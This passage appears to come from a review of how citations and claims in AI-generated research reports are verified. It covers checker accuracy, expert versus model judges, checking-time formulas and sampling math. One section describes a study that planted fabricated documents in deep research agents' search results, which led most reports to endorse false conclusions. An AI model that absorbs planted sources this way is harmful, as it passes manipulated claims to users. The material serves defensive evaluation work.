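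Janse van Rensburg makes the boldest claims. He instructed an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to treat every reference as unverified until it had confirmed the title, authors, year and venue. In September and October 2025, the agent checked 2,581 references in 30 documents. According to the abstract, the agent audited 916 references in 90 minutes and had a false positive rate under 0.5%.

The 916 references came from one doctoral thesis, while the false positive rate comes from 24 articles in PLOS journals with 1,212 references in total. People checked only a sample of the agent's decisions on the articles. The paper gives the number of fabricated references as "3-5" and of wrong years as "8-12", so some cases seem to be unresolved. Without checking every reference by hand, nobody can know how many faults the agent missed.

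The false positive rate also leaves out most of the sound references that the agent couldn't verify. The agent verified an average of 91.7% of the references in the PLOS articles, which leaves roughly 100 unverified. The paper lists 19 to 30 problems. Even if each problem was in a different unverified reference, about 70 to 80 of them had no known fault, so someone checking the unverified references by hand would find that most were sound. These figures support Janse van Rensburg's advice to use the method only for a first screening.

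### The 939 phantoms

Wrongly flagging a reference wastes some of an author's time, but thousands of wrong flags can also produce a false finding about a whole field. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, January 2026) audited 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on language models and generative AI. İlter's software could not match 939 of them, or 17.0%. He called these "phantoms" and argued that AI tools were causing lasting decay in the scientific record. He calculated that half of all citations would become unverifiable in about 3.7 generations of papers.

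The paper's own breakdown, however, attributed 737 of the phantoms to text that PDF extraction had corrupted. Another 154 had DOIs that didn't work, but the software had cut short at least 33 of these DOIs before testing them, as in "10.48550/ar". Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, had no recognisable match. İlter still described 17% as a probable lower bound, because another 1,780 references were inconclusive and some of those might also be invented.

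İlter classed those 48 as pure hallucinations only because the software's best match for each was less than 25% similar. A genuine blog post or technical report that is missing from the databases could score just as low. The number of invented references among the 939 could therefore be lower than 48, or higher if some of those with broken DOIs were also invented. He also noted that better text extraction could recover most of the phantoms.

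The software could also miss fake references, because it accepted any reference whose DOI led to a working page. It didn't compare the page with the reference, so an invented reference with a real article's DOI would have passed.

İlter's breakdown is a good reason to distrust any high rate of invented references that software reports and nobody has checked by hand. Checking even 50 randomly chosen phantoms would probably have exposed the problem, since by that breakdown about 39 of them would have been real papers with garbled text.

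### When invented references enter the databases

Every checker treats a work as real if it finds a matching record. This becomes less reliable as invented references appear in published papers. Abbonato warns that papers written with undisclosed AI help are themselves cited, which can bring fabricated references into the scholarly record and make them look legitimate.

A fake reference can start to pass automatic checks without anyone intending to deceive. Once a published paper cites an invented article, Google Scholar may list the article, and a second author may copy the entry. A program checking the second paper then finds an exact title match, so raising the similarity threshold doesn't help. If the program treats several citations of the same title as evidence that a work exists, it becomes more likely to accept the fake each time someone copies it.

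Invented references are more likely to turn up in some sources than in others. Crossref's records come from the publishers that register works, so an invented article shouldn't appear there unless someone registers it. The open web has no such barrier. Denny and colleagues print several invented references in full as examples, and a search for one of those titles may now lead to their article. A program that accepts any scholarly page containing the title would then wrongly conclude that the invented work exists. Storing earlier results adds another risk. The checker in *CiteAudit* saves time by reusing references it has already verified, so a fake that passes once could keep passing.

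A program can resist contamination by ignoring entries that come only from other papers' reference lists and requiring a publisher's record or the work itself. But many genuine reports, theses and older books have no publisher's record online, so this stricter rule also wrongly flags more references. None of the tests above measured how many fakes already pass because of contaminated databases. That would require a set of invented references that other papers have since copied, and most test sets contain altered or newly generated references that haven't had time to enter any database.

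## How accurately do experts and software judge a claim?

People and programs both make mistakes when judging whether evidence supports a claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues measured how often these mistakes occur, using claims from deep research reports. Specialists working alone judged 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing AI agents' verdicts, they judged 90.9% correctly. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the test claims.

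### Splitting, searching and judging

Most fact-checking programs split a text into claims, search for evidence on each one and judge whether the evidence supports it. SAFE splits each sentence into individual facts, runs a series of Google searches on each one, and judges the fact from the snippets in the results. VeriScore skips unverifiable statements, such as opinions, and checks the rest in a single pass. After each search, FIRE either judges the claim or, if the evidence isn't sufficient, runs another query. FactCheck-GPT also writes corrections.

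This works well for simple facts, such as the year a company was founded, but less well for the invented sentence about walking, which contains at least three atomic facts: walking lowers systolic blood pressure, the drop is 9 points, and the finding applies to adults with mild hypertension. A snippet from the abstract might confirm the first and third, but is unlikely to show the table that limits the 9-point drop to people on medication. The program will probably either flag the claim because it finds no support for the number, or accept the claim because a snippet is on the right subject.

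Some claims can't be judged from a single passage. One report that Huang and colleagues examined called reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error) the most promising approach to scheduling under changing conditions. To judge that claim, a specialist had to check whether several recent reviews ranked it above other approaches. They didn't, so the specialist marked the claim inconclusive.

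Splitting a sentence also multiplies false flags, because one wrongly flagged part is enough to fail the whole sentence.

### Specialists working alone

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published on the subjects they would check. Each student wrote six research questions, and three deep research systems (from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project) wrote reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports in five fields, which implies only five students. The students judged about 40 claims per report against any literature they could find.

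The researchers already knew the answers for 143 of the 621 test claims. They had planted errors in 120 of these, based on mistakes they had seen in real reports. In one claim, they swapped the findings of two papers. In another, they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main one. The other 23 claims were narrow statements that their citations confirmed. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

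The 60.8% corresponds to 87 correct answers out of 143. Of the hidden claims, 120 were planted errors and 23 were sound, so someone who called every one unsupported would have scored 84%. But the 60.8% doesn't estimate how often specialists are right about ordinary claims. They caught between 64 and 87 of the planted errors, depending on how many sound claims they judged correctly, which puts their sensitivity between 53% and 73%. If 27% of claims were unsupported, a specialist with a sensitivity of 53% who never flagged a sound claim would be right about 87% of the time.

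After leaving out the planted errors, Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The share in whole reports is probably lower, because when choosing claims to test they favoured those that were central to a report's argument or that an AI agent had already flagged.

Specialists working in their own fields, with money at stake, missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. Natural errors may be easier or harder to spot, and five people are too few to represent experts in general.

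### Reviewing an agent's verdicts

In the next three rounds, an AI agent judged the same claims. Where it disagreed with the current answer, it gave its own verdict and reasons, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. The first round used SmolAgents, a general-purpose program running on GPT-4.1. The second and third used DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own agent, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

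Some of that gain may come from looking at the same claims again. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked its answers without an agent, so they can't separate the effect of the AI's evidence from the effect of checking a second, third and fourth time.

They did record how each verdict changed in the first round. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| | Agent right (104 claims) | Agent wrong (39 claims) |
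|---|---|---|
| Specialist right when working alone | 64 (62%) | 23 (59%) |
| Specialist right after the review | 96 (92%) | 19 (49%) |

The agent was wrong in 39 cases, and the specialist's final verdict was also wrong in 20 of them. The specialist abandoned a correct answer after the agent disagreed in only four of the 20. In the other 16, the specialist had already made the mistake alone. Such mistakes are likely to remain after the review because the specialist is asked to reconsider only when the agent disagrees.

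The specialists and the agent gave different answers on 63 claims, and the specialists ended up with the right answer on 51 of them (81%). On the 80 claims where the two had independently agreed, their shared answer was right on 64 (80%). So on these difficult claims, an answer that a specialist and an AI agreed on was no more reliable than one the specialist reached by resolving a disagreement. These figures come from the weakest of the three agents, and the stronger ones left fewer errors. Still, a person who uses AI to check a report should reopen the source for important claims even when the AI agrees.

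The specialists had committed to an answer before they saw the agent's. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people see the AI's work while they are still deciding. They asked crowd workers to judge sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Across all 1,918 sentences, the workers were 75.1% accurate and the researchers' AI checker was 87.7% accurate. The researchers then took the 280 sentences about which the checker was least confident and varied how much of its work they showed people.

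Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning raised people's accuracy from 71% to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quoted passages worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and didn't fall on the others (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

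Jain and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 91.3% on the full set, by accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and taking a majority vote of people who were shown quoted passages for the rest. But once the pool of workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set reached 82.7%, and the passages no longer improved their answers on the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made their answers worse.

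This favours having an AI find the relevant passages for the person checking a report, but showing its verdict only after they have reached their own. The evidence is strongest for people with little practice and for claims on which the AI's confidence is low.

### How the programs scored

Huang and colleagues also ran several programs on the 621 test claims and scored them against the final answers. In the table below, the third column is the false-flag rate. The fourth is calculated from the published accuracy, assuming that 60% of the claims were supported, a share that fits the paper's other figures.

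| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | about 76% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 49% | about 61% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 79% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | about 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 24% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | about 57% | $0.21 |
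| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 76% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 80% | Not given |

All but the last ran on GPT-4.1. The first four rely on snippets, and none of them beat a program that answered "supported" every time, which would have scored about 60%. SAFE, for example, caught about as many unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval did, but it also flagged more than half of the sound ones, mostly because its searches found nothing that confirmed them. GPT-Researcher, a deep research agent that the researchers adapted for checking, instead passed nearly everything, because it accepted sources that were merely on the right topic.

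DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context. It then plans up to five searches, collects up to 40 documents and has a smaller model summarise them. Because summaries leave out details, it also writes specific questions for each document, such as which group of patients a figure describes. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

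The cheaper version checks related claims together so that they can share evidence. Its accuracy is seven points lower, nearly all because it passes more unsupported claims. It misses about 43% of them, up from about 24%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, but it matters a great deal to someone using the program to find errors.

DeepFact-Eval's scores are probably too high, because the specialists reviewed its verdicts before settling on the answer key. Whenever they wrongly accepted a verdict, or made the same mistake themselves, the test counts the agent as correct. SAFE and the other snippet programs had no such influence on the answer key. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, but it could explain much smaller ones. The answer key also contains errors, since the specialists still got 9% of the hidden claims wrong after the last round.

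A test on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims with published answers, avoids that problem. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the 188 answers. Huang and colleagues then re-examined the 29 disagreements and raised the agent's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Their review could only raise the score, because it left out the claims on which the agent and SciFact agreed. In 12 of the disagreements, they decided that SciFact's own evidence didn't justify its answer, and credited the agent. For the other 17, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which was which. They could settle only ten, and favoured the published answer in six of those.

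### Agreement between experts and model judges

Studies of citation support usually use a language model as the judge. A narrower question is whether the model agrees with a person when both can see the cited evidence.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had 15 researchers in language technology and AI assess 80 claims from generated reports, using excerpts from the cited papers. The software judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported its claim. These figures rose to 75% and 81% when claims from one system, which were often hard to understand, were excluded.

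In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model passed a claim that the researcher had rejected. On these figures, the model's judgments would give a citation recall about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers' would. If other judges are as lenient, recall figures such as the 64.5% that Hirsch and colleagues measured for AI-Q are too high.

A person's verdict isn't a fixed standard either. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 45 sets of system answers covering 36 topics. They gave the same verdict on a three-level scale 56% of the time when the people judged without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. Another person then reviewed the disagreements and matched GPT-4o more closely than the first human judge. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found low agreement among two people and two models on 100 biomedical outputs,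 chosen to include many difficult cases. One of the models rarely agreed with either person, so a result can depend on which judge the researchers used.

Agreement rises when people see the model's verdict first. In the TREC study, it was 72% when people edited GPT-4o's verdicts instead of starting from scratch. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a higher figure for a different task, scoring reports on a list of quality criteria. Five annotators saw the model's scores and reasoning and called 97.5% of them reasonable. These designs can't show whether people agreed because the model was right or because seeing its answer swayed them. An agreement rate is much stronger evidence if people judge the items before seeing the model's answer.

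Detailed knowledge of a subject seems to make people less willing to defer to a model. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases in which the experts had disagreed with the model about whether a passage was relevant to a question. Experts judging questions they had written themselves switched to the model's answer less often than experts judging questions near their field, and more often called the difference a matter of opinion. Whether a passage is relevant to a question is more subjective than whether it supports a claim, so the pattern may be weaker for factual claims.

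### A second model as checker

Asking a second model about a doubtful verdict helps more if the two models make different mistakes. Hwang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the models' overall scores for reports were strongly correlated (0.73 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). This doesn't prove that the models share errors, because good judges would also agree with one another. But none of them matched the experts' preferences much better than the original judge did, so changing the model didn't solve the problem.

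Huang and colleagues replaced the specialists with agents that reviewed one another's verdicts on the hidden claims. In every pairing, the verdicts became more accurate after review, even when the reviewer was the weaker agent. Review worked about equally well whichever agent did it, which suggests that the gain came from combining what the two had found. The reviewer could only choose between the two existing answers, so it could not fix a mistake that both agents had made.

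These experiments show why asking the same chatbot to "check your sources" is weak protection, since it tends to run similar searches and find the same pages. Finding out whether a model is more lenient towards its own text would require a different experiment, in which the same model judges comparable claims from its own reports and from other models' reports.

### When the source is false

An accurate summary of a false source passes a support check. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily false sources get into reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write supporting documents in the style of research papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts. They kept only documents that five models with web search all recognised as misleading. They then inserted some of these into the search results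 of two open-source deep research agents, without publishing anything on the web.

None of the reports reached the false conclusion when no document was planted, but an average of 54.7% endorsed it when one was. With three planted documents, the rate was 61.0% when they looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The timing of the documents mattered more than their style. When the false documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5% of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 40.5% when they were there from the start and the agent still had time to find evidence against them.

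The models could recognise the false documents when that was their only task. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had written every document in the final set and had flagged them all. When the same model powered the two research agents, 60% of one agent's reports and 65% of the other's still adopted the false conclusion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to verify evidence as it takes it in, and again as it writes.

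They also had a second agent, running on the same model, check and correct each finished report claim by claim. For one of the two research agents, this reduced the share of reports with the false conclusion from between 60% and 76%, depending on the model, to between 20% and 58%. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation. A person who rechecks a claim with the same search terms runs the same risk.

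These are worst-case conditions because the researchers designed the documents to be relevant and convincing, and placed them where the agents would find them. The experiment therefore shows that one false source can be enough, but not how often this happens in practice.

A source can also be wrong without any deception. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a report said that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts, and cited a paper. The paper does say this, citing an earlier work, so the claim passes a check of whether the cited paper supports it. DeepFact-Eval also accepted the claim. A human checker opened the earlier work and found that it had used existing language models as judges rather than training special ones.

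## How does the effort grow with claims and sources?

The time a full check takes depends on how many sources a report cites, how many claim-source pairs it contains, and how many of its claims no single source can settle. A simple formula combines them:

T = S(a + b) + P·c + U·d

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Distinct sources | 40 |
| a | Existence check for one source | 1 minute |
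| b | Getting and opening one source | 3 minutes |
| P | Claim-source pairs | 150 |
| c | Finding the relevant passage and judging whether it supports the claim | 4 minutes |
| U | Claims that no single source settles | 15 |
| d | Open search for evidence on one such claim | 30 minutes |

The times are assumed, not measured. Finding and opening the sources would take 160 minutes, judging the pairs 600 and the open searches 450, for a total of 1,210 minutes, or about 20 hours. Existence checks account for only 40 of those minutes, so a program that did them perfectly would still leave the checker with more than 19 hours of work.

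An existence check takes longer when the reference is fabricated, because the checker can't stop at the first matching record. If 8 of the 40 references were fabricated and each of those 8 took 10 minutes to check instead of 1, checking all 40 would take 112 minutes.

Those 8 references would also leave about 30 claims without a source, assuming each claim cites one source and the claims are spread evenly over the sources. Deleting the claims takes almost no effort, but finding out whether they are true would take 30 open searches, or 15 hours.

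### What grows in proportion and what grows faster

If the time per item stays the same, the time spent on sources, pairs and unsettled claims grows in proportion to the number of each. Doubling all three doubles the total to about 40 hours.

Reusing sources saves time because the checker has to find and open each one only once. If each of the 150 pairs had its own source, the extra 110 sources would add more than seven hours. Reuse probably also reduces c, since a checker who has already read a paper's results table will find the next figure faster.

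Writers vary in how often they reuse sources. Baethge and Jergas estimate that medical authors use each reference 1.56 times on average. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) ran checking software on manuscripts with a similar ratio, a median of 60.5 claims to 39 references. If each claim has one source, a paper of that size would take more than six and a half hours to check at the assumed times, not counting open searches.

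AI-written reports can have many more claim-source pairs. Literature reports from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant, had about 74 to 78 in-text citations each and tended to cite the same works repeatedly, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). The two deep research agents that Rao and colleagues tested supplied about 41 and 113 links per report.

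Looking for contradictions within a report is different, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims. A report with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 150 claims make 11,175 pairs. Comparing them all at 10 seconds each would take 31 hours, longer than the rest of the check. Doubling the claims to 300 raises the number of pairs to 44,850.

Claims on unrelated topics, such as blood pressure and the price of gym membership, don't need to be compared. Sorting the 150 claims into 15 topics of 10 and comparing claims only within each topic leaves 675 comparisons, which take less than two hours. However, the checker may miss a contradiction between claims filed under different topics.

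### "No study has shown" and "most studies find"

A claim that "no study has shown" something is easy to refute, since one counterexample is enough. Confirming it is much harder, because no source lists everything that researchers haven't found. The checker can only search until further searches seem unlikely to find anything, and may still miss a relevant study that is in another language or uses different terms.

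Claims that something is new have the same problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Only 38% had any public description of how they check that an idea is new, though Ding and colleagues caution that their coders agreed less often on this question than on whether the code was public.

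To confirm that "most studies find" an effect, the checker has to find the relevant studies, read each one's result and count them. For 20 studies, opening and reading alone takes 140 minutes at the assumed times (b + c = 7 minutes each). The checker must also decide whether a trial of 30 people should count as much as a trial of 3,000. At 140 minutes each, the example's 15 unsettled claims would take 35 hours instead of 7.5, so the assumed 30 minutes per claim allows only for a quick search. Those 30 minutes are close to the average in *DeepFact*, whose specialists spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim.

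If a recent systematic review has counted the studies, the checker can compare such a claim with the review, as with any other claim-source pair. This takes a few minutes instead of a few hours, but it relies on the review's search having been thorough.

Open searches do find problems. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built software that checks the claims in submitted papers against other literature, derivations and code. Its literature check reads the cited papers and looks for uncited related work. Including this check raised the share of known problems the software found by 14.6 percentage points.

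### Measured times

Measured times for checking AI drafts come from an experiment at Indiana University between April and August 2023, described in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Scientific Review Articles* (Kacena, Plotkin and Fehrenbacher, 2024). Teams wrote review articles on three topics in bone research and logged their hours in a time-tracking app. For each topic, people wrote one first draft, and ChatGPT (GPT-4) was meant to write two others. For the "AI-only" draft, ChatGPT chose the references, mostly from memory. For the "AI-assisted" draft, it worked from papers the human writers had already collected.

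The results for each topic appear in a separate article. *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* (Margetts, Karnik and colleagues, 2024) covers Alzheimer's disease and bone, *Using AI to Write a Review Article* (Nazzal, Morris and colleagues, 2024) covers how nerves affect fracture healing, and *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* (Awosanya, Harris and colleagues, 2024) covers COVID-19 and bone. The last column below gives the hours per reference.

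| First draft | References | Incorrect | Fact-checking | Minutes per reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, AI-only | 43 | 44% | 8.35 hours | 12 |
| Alzheimer's, AI-assisted | 70 | 9% | 7.08 hours | 6 |
| Fractures, AI-only | 55 | 78% | 27.12 hours | 30 |
| Fractures, AI-assisted | 176 in-text citations | 14% | 7.43 hours | 2.5 |
| COVID-19, AI-only | 113 | 71% | 28.36 hours | 15 |
| COVID-19, AI-assisted | 89 | 20% | 11.00 hours | 7 |

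AI-only drafts took 12 to 30 minutes per reference, and AI-assisted drafts took 2.5 to 7. The formula predicts some of this gap, because the teams already had the papers behind the AI-assisted drafts and needed little time to find and open them. The AI-only drafts also had far more faults, and the fact-checkers replaced citations that were fabricated or didn't match the sentence, so the logged hours probably include some repair. The error rates are only roughly comparable, because all the citations counted as incorrect in the AI-assisted fracture draft were cases of plagiarism.

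The AI-assisted fracture draft gives the best estimate of c because its authors counted in-text citations and had the papers available. Using 2.5 minutes instead of 4 reduces the example's total from about 20 hours to about 16. All three teams logged fact-checking as a single activity, so their figures can't replace the assumed times for the existence check, opening a source or an open search. The teams' figures also come from six drafts by people with different amounts of experience.

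For software, fetching the sources can take longer than judging the claims. Mocan and colleagues' program took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and retrieval typically accounted for more than 65% of that time. In a separate test on 992 references, the program obtained the full text of only 57.6%, with 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 papers it failed to get, 231 had no free copy, and another 113 had a free copy that the program missed.

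When papers are unavailable, a check takes less time only because part of it is left undone. If 42% of the example's sources were unavailable, the checker could judge only about 86 of the 150 pairs, which would save more than four hours but leave 64 pairs unchecked.

A program's verdicts also take time to review. On 145 claim-source pairs from eight manuscripts, Mocan and colleagues' program gave the same verdict as a human annotator 71% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because the program rated a claim partially supported when the annotator rated it fully supported, and a person has to reread the source to resolve them. Part of the difficulty is finding the right passage, which the program did for 98% of claims when it had only an abstract to search and for 68% when it had a full paper.

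Yue and colleagues found that reviewers who used a report from the FactReview software spent 74.1% less time on each paper than reviewers working alone, and identified an average of 9.4 problems instead of 5.6. The study covered 36 papers, and the software's developers ran it. The reviewers were assessing the papers' own claims, including experiments and proofs, so the time saved may differ for someone checking citations in a literature review.

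### When does AI drafting save time?

AI drafting saves time only if

G + T + R < H,

where G is the time to generate the draft, T the time to check it, R the time to repair it and H the time to write a text of the same quality by hand. H includes whatever checking and editing a handwritten text needs.

Generating the report usually takes the smallest share of the time. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) reports that a GPT deep research system took about 1,100 seconds (18 minutes) per report on average, though it occasionally stalled for more than an hour. If checking takes 20 hours, a faster model would make almost no difference to the total.

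A more accurate model mainly reduces the work of fixing errors. In the same paper, adding a self-checking step to another system raised the share of citations that supported their claims from 89.9% to 93.7%. In a report with 150 claim-citation pairs, that would reduce the number of faulty pairs from about 15 to about 9. The checker doesn't know which 9 are faulty, so they still have to read all 150 or accept the risk of checking only some.

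Four comparisons include times for both sides, and three of them are from the Indiana experiment. The fourth is from *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK government on how new technology affects growth and productivity.

| Topic | Written by people | AI-assisted | AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's and bone | 78.0 hours | 64.9 hours | 35.6 hours |
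| Healing of fractures | 167.9 hours | 164.6 hours | 118.2 hours |
| COVID-19 and bone | 114.7 hours | 219.1 hours | Abandoned |
| Technology and productivity | 117.8 hours | 90.5 hours | Not tested |

AI assistance cut the time by 2% to 23% on three topics and nearly doubled it on the fourth. Nazzal and colleagues say in their discussion that the human-written paper took over 35 hours longer than either AI paper, but the difference from the AI-assisted paper is 3.3 hours in their table.

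Editing was the main problem with the AI-assisted paper on COVID-19. Students and faculty spent 128 hours editing the draft, more than the human-written paper took from start to finish. The writers' experience may explain much of the difference. A senior postdoctoral researcher led the human-written paper, while a medical student with one earlier first-author publication led the AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted total also includes 45 hours of literature review copied over from the human-written paper, but without those hours it would still be about 59 hours longer than the human-written total.

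The AI-only papers saved the most time, partly because nobody logged any hours for reviewing the literature. For the AI-only fracture paper, the author did much of that work during editing, keeping only 12 of ChatGPT's 55 references and adding 134 others. Peer reviewers asked for only minor changes to the finished article but wanted the other two fracture papers extensively reorganised. The AI-only Alzheimer's paper took 42 fewer hours than the human-written one, but that saving can't all be due to ChatGPT, because its lead writer was an experienced faculty member and the other two Alzheimer's papers were led by medical students.

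Egan and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison. In early 2024, two junior researchers with similar experience worked separately from the same brief, one of them using ChatGPT, Claude 2 and two tools for finding papers. The AI-assisted researcher finished a first draft 36 hours sooner. The government partners thought it weaker than the human draft, and revising it took 27 hours, compared with 18.25 for the human draft, which used up about a quarter of the time saved. Egan and colleagues judged the final reviews similar in quality, although one included 20 studies and the other 22, with only four in common. With one researcher on each side, ordinary differences between people could account for the remaining saving of about 27 hours.

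In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists wrote an assessment of Atlantic Ocean currents with a tool running on Google's Gemini. The tool logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work, which leaves out any reading or proofreading done outside it. The scientists, who are among the paper's authors, estimated that similar work normally takes 100 to 200 hours, but nobody wrote a second assessment without AI for comparison.

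Many studies time only one step. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* found 56 that reported time or workload saved on a specific part of a literature review. Such a saving counts towards break-even only if later steps don't use it up. For Egan and colleagues, revision used up part of the saving.

The four two-sided comparisons used models from 2023 and early 2024. Current systems can search for and open papers themselves, which should reduce the repair work. But if they also produce longer reports with more citations, checking will take longer.

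### Revising a report reopens finished checks

A support check applies to one wording of a claim and one citation. If a model then rewrites the paragraph, it may drop a qualifier, change a number or move the citation, and the earlier check no longer covers the sentence. When Awosanya and colleagues asked ChatGPT to shorten a section and keep its sources, it tended to group several citations after one sentence, so some were no longer next to the claims they supported.

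In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from revision by having five deep research agents write reports and then revise them in response to simulated feedback. Some feedback asked for missing content, some asked for a change of format, such as bullet points, and some only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

The agents made more than 90% of the requested edits in most tests, but they also damaged or removed 16% to 28% of the content that the earlier version had covered, depending on the agent. Chen and colleagues measured this loss against a list of points that a good report should include, not by the share of sentences that changed.

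Citations also got worse. For the four agents that supplied them, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. Even after a format request, the share for OpenAI's agent (the o4-mini version) fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. Perplexity's agent did worst when told only to reflect and revise, returning a report with no citations 68% of the time.

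In the worked example, judging all 150 pairs again takes 10 hours. Three rounds of revision, each followed by a full recheck, would therefore add 30 hours to the original 20, plus the time for any new sources. If each round changed only a fifth of the pairs and the checker knew which ones, rechecking would add 6 hours. Finishing the revisions before starting the support check, and making later corrections by hand, one sentence at a time, takes even less time.

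Giving the edits to a separate model only partly solves the problem. When Chen and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's agent on requests for new content, it damaged 10.7% of the earlier content instead of 29.6%, but citation support fell by 30 percentage points instead of 22.

Software that compares two versions of a text can show which sentences have changed, but not always which citations have. If a model renumbers the reference list, a sentence can keep its wording and citation number even though that number now refers to a different paper. Buck and colleagues report that their tool sometimes made mistakes when reconciling reference numbers. Their workflow merged separately written sections into one report with a single reference list, then checked the references automatically at the end.

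## When is a spot check enough?

Most readers can't spend 20 hours on a full check, so they may check some of the citations and hope the rest are similar. A modest sample gives a good estimate of how faulty a report is but is a poor way to make sure no fabricated reference remains.

Suppose a report has 150 claim-source pairs. A reader checks 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 8 fail the support check. The best estimate of the report's error rate is 16%, and the true rate is probably between 8% and 24%. At four minutes per pair, checking the sample takes 3 hours 20 minutes, compared with 10 hours for all 150. The sample may be enough to decide whether to rely on the report, but there are probably about 16 more faulty pairs among the 100 that the reader didn't check.

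In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from a batch of goods and then accepts or rejects the whole batch, as the US standards institute NIST explains in *What is Acceptance Sampling?* The US military sampled bullets this way in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Inspectors also sample when checking everything would cost too much or take too long. Looking up a reference doesn't destroy it, so only saving time or money can justify checking just a sample. Sampling saves little time when checking whether sources exist, since looking up all 40 in the earlier example took 40 minutes of the 20 hours. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that a company can be sure every item meets its standard only by inspecting them all.

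### What a random sample misses

Suppose a list of N references contains k fakes, and a checker looks up n references at random. Let C(N, n) be the number of different sets of n references in the list. To miss every fake, the checker must draw all n from the N − k real references, and there are C(N − k, n) ways to do that. Every set is equally likely, so

chance of missing every fake = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

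With 100 references, 2 fakes and a random sample of 20, the first fake has an 80 in 100 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 79 in 99 chance of being outside it too. Multiplying these gives a 64% chance that the spot check misses both fakes.

| Fakes among 100 references | Chance that a sample of 20 misses them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
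|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95 |
| 2 | 64% | 78 |
| 5 | 32% | 45 |
| 10 | 10% | 25 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 13 |

Checking thirteen references is enough to expose a list in which a fifth are fake. But most published papers with fake references have only one or two, and a small sample will usually miss those.

Finding one fake is also easier than finding them all. If two of 100 references are fake, checking 78 finds at least one fake 95% of the time but finds both only 61% of the time. A 95% chance of finding both requires checking 98.

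To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake reference, the checker needs to look up roughly 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of the list, where k is the number of fakes. *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling* tabulates this expression. The share to check doesn't depend on the length of the list, so two fakes require checking about 78% of any list, or 777 references out of 1,000. If the list grows but the proportion of fakes stays the same, the number of checks hardly increases. When a fifth of 1,000 references are fake, 14 checks are enough.

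The same arithmetic applies to batches of papers. According to Kim and colleagues, GPTZero audited all 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53. A random sample of 100 papers would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 53.

### What a clean sample shows

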